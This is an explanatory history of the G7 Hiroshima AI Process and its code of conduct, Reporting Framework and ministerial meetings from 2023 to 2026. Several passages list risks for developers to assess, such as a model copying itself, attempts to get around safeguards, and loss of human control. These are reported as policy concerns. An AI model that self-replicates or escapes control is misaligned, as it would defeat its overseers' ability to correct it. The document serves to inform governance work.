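The ministers met by video the same day for one hour, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), which left little time to do more than approve what officials had prepared. In the G7's September statement (2023), the ministers endorsed the OECD report, work on guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and joint projects, all to be presented to the leaders. In April they had planned only discussions, but they now called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society".

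The ministers also published ten draft principles for developers, which officials revised over the next seven weeks. The officials extended the first principle, on safety measures before release, to the whole life of a system, and added incident reporting to the fourth, on sharing information. They qualified the principle on watermarking with "where technically feasible" and wrote an 11th, on training data, personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had said they were still considering.

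On 30 October the leaders published the 11 principles and the code of conduct. In the G7 leaders' statement (2023), they welcomed both documents and called on developers to commit to the code. They also asked the ministers to complete a "comprehensive policy framework" and draw up a work plan by the end of the year. Arab News (2023) reported that Hideki Murai, Japan's deputy chief cabinet secretary, called the guidelines a "great achievement" for the presidency.

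The ministers finished the framework on 1 December, again by video. Most of it already existed, as it consisted of the OECD report, the principles, the code and the joint projects. The main new text in the G7's December statement (2023) was a version of the principles for all "AI actors", including those who deploy or use AI. In the work plan, the ministers promised to seek support from other governments, persuade more developers to commit to the code, and propose ways to monitor whether developers follow it. They also adopted a separate statement on DFFT, according to *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers’ Meeting Held* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The leaders affirmed the AI framework when they met online on 6 December.

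### What developers should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". These systems include foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Six of the actions account for most of the changes a developer would have to make.

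| Subject | What developers should do | How the wording limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test systems internally and with independent outsiders, at several stages and especially before release | Developers attend to the listed risks "as appropriate" |
| Public reporting | Publish a report on every significant new release, with test results and known limitations | The list of contents is a set of examples |
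| Incidents | Share information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | No definition of an incident and no deadline; sharing with authorities is "as appropriate" |
| Security | Guard against theft and insiders, partly by restricting access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Security should suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved" |
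| Content marking | Use watermarks or similar techniques so that users can identify AI-generated content | Only "where technically feasible" |
| Training data | Manage data quality and protect personal data and copyright | Developers "are encouraged" to take "appropriate" measures |

The code's passage on testing is its most specific. One method is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The code lists risks to look for, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure. Under the code, developers should also consider whether a model could copy itself or train other models, and whether one event could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Nothing in the Takamatsu or Turin texts was nearly as specific. But the G7 set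 no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a release. The code states only in general terms that systems posing "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights are not acceptable.

The G7 wanted the hidden data in marked content to identify the model or service that made the content, but not necessarily the user. It also wanted developers to try to provide tools that let people check whether something came from their systems.

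The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has nearly the same 11 headings as the code, but less detail under them and no list of risks. It also contains a promise to write the code, although the leaders issued the two together, so officials had probably finished the principles first. Although the code is more detailed, it is less strict about the transparency of training data. Under the principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", which the code lists as just one of several measures they "could" take.

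The December principles for all AI actors cover a company that buys a chatbot for customer service as well as the laboratory that built it. In September the ministers had said they would develop principles for deployment and use. They adopted the developers' 11 principles, for others to apply "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a 12th on responsible use. Under the 12th, AI actors should improve their own and other people's digital skills, including their understanding of risks such as disinformation, and share information about new dangers. A customer-service company can do little about the security of model weights, and the ministers acknowledged that some elements could apply only to developers, but they left each organization to work out which ones.

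### The case against the code, and for it

The main criticism of the code is that it is not binding. The G7 described it as "voluntary guidance", and much of its wording is so broad that a developer can satisfy it by deciding for itself what is appropriate. Governments have just as much freedom. Jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions, so two countries could follow the code faithfully and still have very different rules.

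The code's defenders reply that G7 members would not have agreed to a stricter text. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post noted that the EU was ahead in regulating AI, while Japan and the United States took a more hands-off approach. A binding text would have required Japan and the United States to accept rules they did not want, or the EU to weaken a law it was about to finish. A voluntary code could coexist with the AI Act in Europe and take the place of legislation elsewhere. The G7 also presented it as a stopgap for developers to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. It was ready eleven months after ChatGPT's release, sooner than any of the three could have passed a major law from scratch.

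Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* compared AI regulation across the G7 with the code and reported a high degree of interoperability, which is some evidence that the code fits the members' different systems. The article also proposes steps for turning the principles into "actionable policies", which suggests how much the G7 had left undone. A company that works in several G7 countries benefits from a code that is compatible with all their laws, but wording this flexible would be compatible with almost any law.

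The defenders are probably right that nothing stricter would have won agreement in 2023. But the code made AI safer only if it led developers to do things they would not otherwise have done. Seven American companies had already made similar promises to the White House in July 2023, including outside testing and watermarking, so the code may have added little for them. The G7 also had no way yet to check what developers did, because the monitoring that ministers had promised began only with the Reporting Framework, which dates from February 2025, according to the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

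The G7 Research Group assessed 20 commitments from the Hiroshima summit, none of them specifically on AI. The only digital commitment was to "seek to increase trust across our digital ecosystem" and to counter authoritarian influence. The leaders had copied that sentence word for word from the ministers' section on data flows at Takasaki. Hazra and Bisagni gave every member full marks except Italy, which got 0, for an average of +0.88, or 94%. *G7 France* gives a slightly higher figure of 97% for the 2023 digital commitments.

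The evidence in Canada's entry includes a voluntary code for generative AI, which its government announced in September 2023, and the leaders' support for the Hiroshima framework in December. It also includes cybersecurity certification for defence suppliers and a law that makes online platforms pay news publishers, so Canada could have earned its full marks without doing anything about AI.

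## Implementation, adoption and frontier risks, 2024 to 2026

### Italy and the monitoring of the code

In December 2023 the ministers promised to propose ways of monitoring whether developers follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. Italy took over this task when it assumed the presidency in January 2024. The industry, technology and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), a paper by the director of the G7 Research Group, reports that they made 44 commitments, 31 of them on AI.

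The ministers moved slowly on the code. According to the UK government's summary, *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they agreed "to explore the development of mechanisms to monitor" how developers apply it. The G7 leaders were more concrete when they met in Apulia in June. They referred to a "forthcoming reporting framework" for the code and promised to work towards a brand, or label, for organizations that take part voluntarily. Monitoring now meant that developers would describe their own conduct. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with developers that summer.

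The ministers also worked on governments' own use of AI. They attached a public-sector toolkit to the March declaration to help officials turn principles of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" into policies. An agency that wants to use AI to sort benefit claims, for example, can do little with a principle such as accountability until someone decides who approves the system and who hears complaints about it. The OECD and UNESCO wrote the full toolkit, which governments are not required to use. It is one of several reports prepared for the Italian presidency that the G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings* lists under the ministers' meeting of 15 October at Cernobbio.

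### How the Reporting Framework works

The Reporting Framework went into operation in February 2025. Any organization that develops advanced AI systems can fill in its questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The first version had seven sections:

- how the organization identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and protects its information
- what it publishes about its systems
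- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what research it does on safety and on risks to society
- how it uses AI to serve human and global interests

Answering the framework's questions is voluntary and nobody audits the answers, so readers need other evidence to know whether a company runs the tests it describes. The framework can still put some pressure on developers, because any false statement is published under the company's name, and rivals, customers and journalists can check it against what they know.

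In April 2025, 19 organizations published answers to the questionnaire. According to a Japanese news article, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), 31 had answered version 2.0 by 2 October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so the number from other countries doubled from 12 to 24.

The increase is evidence that interest outlasted the first round, but it is little evidence of safety. The G7 has no agreed list of organizations that build "the most advanced AI systems", so nobody can calculate what share of them the 31 represent. Organizations also choose whether to answer, so developers with poor practices can stay away, while those with good practices lose little by describing them. The totals also do not show how many of the reported practices began before the code existed.

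Japan has meanwhile recruited governments to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the spirit of the process. It started in May 2024 and had 70 members by August 2026, counting the EU. A separate Partners' Community of companies and other organizations had 52 members that October. Joining either is much easier than answering the questionnaire, and 春夏冬 fairly points out that a larger membership does not by itself produce more reporting.

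### Canada 2025: from Kananaskis to Montreal

The G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, in Alberta, from 15 to 17 June 2025. They could not agree on a general communiqué, but they agreed on texts about AI and quantum technology, which the Italian research institute IAI (2025) called a "digital exception". They probably agreed on AI partly because the *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* is about getting companies and governments to use the technology, which no G7 government objects to.

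Kirton counts 47 commitments in the statement, about a third of all those made at the summit, and finds that only eight recognize any risk. For Charlevoix in 2018 he counts 24 commitments on AI, splitting them more finely than the leaders did, and classes 21 as dealing with risk. That 21 looks too high, because it must include at least some of the promises he lists on lifelong learning, involving women in AI and getting small companies to use it. The shift from risk to growth was real, but smaller than these counts suggest.

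The leaders left much of the work to ministers. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, hosted the industry, digital and technology ministers in Montreal on 8 and 9 December, according to ISED, Canada's industry department. In their declaration (G7, 2025), the ministers reported back on most of what the leaders had asked for.

| What the leaders wanted in June | What had happened by December |
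|---|---|
| A blueprint for AI adoption by small firms, with real examples | Canada launched it, and the ministers issued a statement in support |
| A toolkit for companies that deploy AI | The ministers published one, aimed mainly at small firms |
| Exchanges of people with AI skills | The ministers "plan to support" opportunities for students |
| A network of officials working on AI in government, with a shared catalogue of AI tools | The network existed and had held "rapid solution labs"; the catalogue was still in development |
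| Strategic investments in AI for the public sector | The ministers named none |
| A work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year | The energy ministers had delivered it in Toronto in October |
| More awareness of the Reporting Framework | The ministers encouraged the OECD to help readers understand the published reports |

This is a good rate of delivery for the G7, partly because of the kind of task involved. Canada could write a blueprint largely by itself, with comments from the other members, while investment would have required every government to find money.

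The ministers' statement on the blueprint begins from the fact that small firms take up AI more slowly than large ones. In it the G7 (2025) recommended action on five subjects:

- **Infrastructure:** better broadband, affordable computing power, and datasets for particular industries with personal details removed. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, could also lower costs.
- **Planning:** pilots and gradual roll-outs, and basic training in AI for managers as well as staff.
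- **Skills:** training for particular jobs, and schemes that place AI specialists inside companies.
- **Money:** joint purchases of AI licences, joint hiring of experts, and help from local banks and chambers of commerce.
- **Rules:** practical guidance for firms without a legal department, and more compatible rules across borders.

The advice is sensible, and some of it, such as joint hiring, is specific enough for a business association to try. But it is weak as a set of promises, because the ministers mostly "see value in" measures or "underline the importance" of them, and they gave no sums or dates.

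In Montreal, the ministers wrote far more about growth than about risk. Only one of the six paragraphs under their heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" is mainly about trust, and even there trust matters because it helps companies adopt AI. The blueprint statement similarly says that small firms worried about their legal position or reputation may not use AI at all, so governments should offer them guidance. Neither text mentions dangerous capabilities, although the Hiroshima code listed them.

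This division of labour is defensible, because a firm with ten employees will never build a frontier model and needs help choosing software more than a policy on biological weapons. The leaders and ministers could also point to the Reporting Framework as the place to address frontier risks. But the framework is voluntary, and in 2025 the ministers did little more for it than ask the OECD for a reading guide.

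The G7's wording also changed, from "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in 2024 to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI at Kananaskis and Montreal in 2025. The Trump administration had dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US government's AI institute in June that year, so the new wording probably suited it.

### The scores for 2024 and 2025

The G7 Research Group again scored the leaders' commitments but not the ministers'. For 2024 it chose the promise that AI would foster "inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". Every member got full marks except France, which got 0, so the average was +0.88, or 94%. The average for all 20 commitments it assessed that year was 92% (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*).

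The 2025 results were lower overall but still high on AI. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives 88% for sustaining investment in AI programmes for small firms, on which Japan and the United States scored 0. It also gives 88% for using AI in energy systems and supply chains, on which Japan and the United Kingdom scored 0. The average for all 20 commitments was 80%. A government that already had a programme for small firms could comply by keeping it. The group did not directly assess any of the eight or so commitments on risk.

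Kirton also reports average compliance of 92% with four AI commitments from earlier summits. One of these, the leaders' 2023 instruction to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, scored 100%, but it was not among the 20 commitments in that year's main compliance report. The score is deserved, though the commitment was only to hold discussions.

### Paris, May 2026

France held the next presidency, and the digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. This time they put security ahead of growth. The G7 (2026) declaration has four priorities: secure AI, AI adoption, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online.

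Under the first, the ministers recognized that AI systems may have design flaws or weak cybersecurity, and that malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The Montreal text had contained nothing similar. The ministers promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and praised the revised Reporting Framework. They also planned discussions on making risk assessment methods easier to compare. These would involve the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government bodies that test AI models cooperate. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a web page introducing the text, lists this part under "AI safety", a term the ministers had avoided in favour of "secure AI".

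They continued Canada's work on adoption with a tool that small firms can use to assess their readiness for AI. They also agreed on shared terms for "AI openness". Developers use "open" to mean different things, from letting people download a model to publishing the data and code behind it, and a company that wants to build on a model needs to know which it is getting.

The ministers had the most trouble agreeing on energy. According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection AI energy impact* (2026), AI's effect on the environment was a key sticking point with the United States, and the ministers covered it only as a matter of energy consumption. The declaration also mentions natural resources several times, but it does not mention emissions or climate change. In 2022, the ministers had given the environment its own heading. In the 2026 declaration, they warned that AI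 will put growing pressure on energy grids and called for investment in energy supply. The published paragraph still contains two stray square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording they have not yet agreed on.

France got several of its projects into the text, including an overview of ways to save resources in the digital sector. The ministers only "note" these projects, without endorsing them.

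The fourth priority produced a common set of principles for protecting minors. According to 春夏冬, there are seven, including age checks, parental controls and designing services to be safe from the start. The ministers also raised concerns about chatbots, naming AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and "manipulative simulated interactions". But two weeks later, Le Couteur (2026), in *Canada not expecting traditional joint communique after G7 leaders meet in France*, reported that senior Canadian officials thought the leaders unlikely to reach consensus on government rules against online harms.

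### Evian and the Canadian proposal

The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. In a joint statement they promised to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

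Both subjects extended beyond the digital ministers' responsibilities. A model that finds weaknesses in banking software is a problem for central banks and cybersecurity agencies, and access to American models depends on the US government. The leaders had assigned work on generative AI to one group of ministers in 2023, but by 2026 it had become unclear which ministers should handle a serious incident.

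Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an AI safety body (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The proposed name, "technology stability board", recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate financial regulation. Like the G7's digital track, the Financial Stability Board cannot make law, but unlike the digital track it has a permanent staff and a mandate to watch for dangers to the whole financial system.

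### The chair's statement of 20 October

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October 2026 to follow up on the Paris and Evian meetings and discuss AI security and the protection of minors. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the discussion on minors, in which France proposed an international platform for scientific work on the risks young people face online.

France issued a chair's statement on AI security, which 春夏冬 describes from a provisional translation by the Japanese government. The statement divides the risks of frontier AI into two groups. The first comes from the systems themselves and includes cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people, for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

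The May declaration had already mentioned misuse in similar terms, but the reference to loss of control was new. The ministers had not mentioned that danger in Montreal or Paris, although Japan had proposed in 2016 that developers should ensure humans can control AI systems, and the Hiroshima code had included a model's ability to copy itself among the risks for developers to consider.

The ministers then discussed what providers of frontier models could do to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of development, including before and during a model's release. Acting before release matters because some harms are hard to reverse once people have access to a model, especially if they can download it. The ministers did not choose among the possible measures or set a risk level at which a company should hold a model back.

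They spent more of their effort on coordination. According to the statement, G7 members need a common approach to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. They would draw on work already under way in the network of testing bodies, at the international and European standards organizations and the OECD, and under the Reporting Framework, with voluntary help from developers and independent experts. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, which can contribute a process it already runs instead of competing for influence over a new institution.

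A footnote lists four existing G7 channels:

| Channel | Who is in it, or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | The officials behind the digital ministers' meetings |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | The foreign ministers' track |

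If a frontier model caused a crisis that affected banks, power companies and foreign relations at once, all four tracks might have to act, and none is in charge of the others. One of several options in the statement is therefore a dedicated high-level group to coordinate them, including when a serious, fast-moving problem affects more than one. The ministers did not decide to create this group. It would be more modest than a stability board, since a group of senior officials needs no staff or budget of its own.

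The statement shows that France, as chair, thought the discussion supported wording about loss of control. Because France issued it in its own name, it does not prove that the United States, for example, has accepted loss of control as a G7 concern.

Three weeks later Canada and France signed a firmer declaration outside the G7. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists four other initial government signatories (Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society signatories. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to "ensure strict compliance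 with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation.

The G7's digital ministers have never agreed on language that strong about frontier AI. Canada and France got it by working with willing partners, including the developers, but none of the other five G7 countries were among the first signatories.
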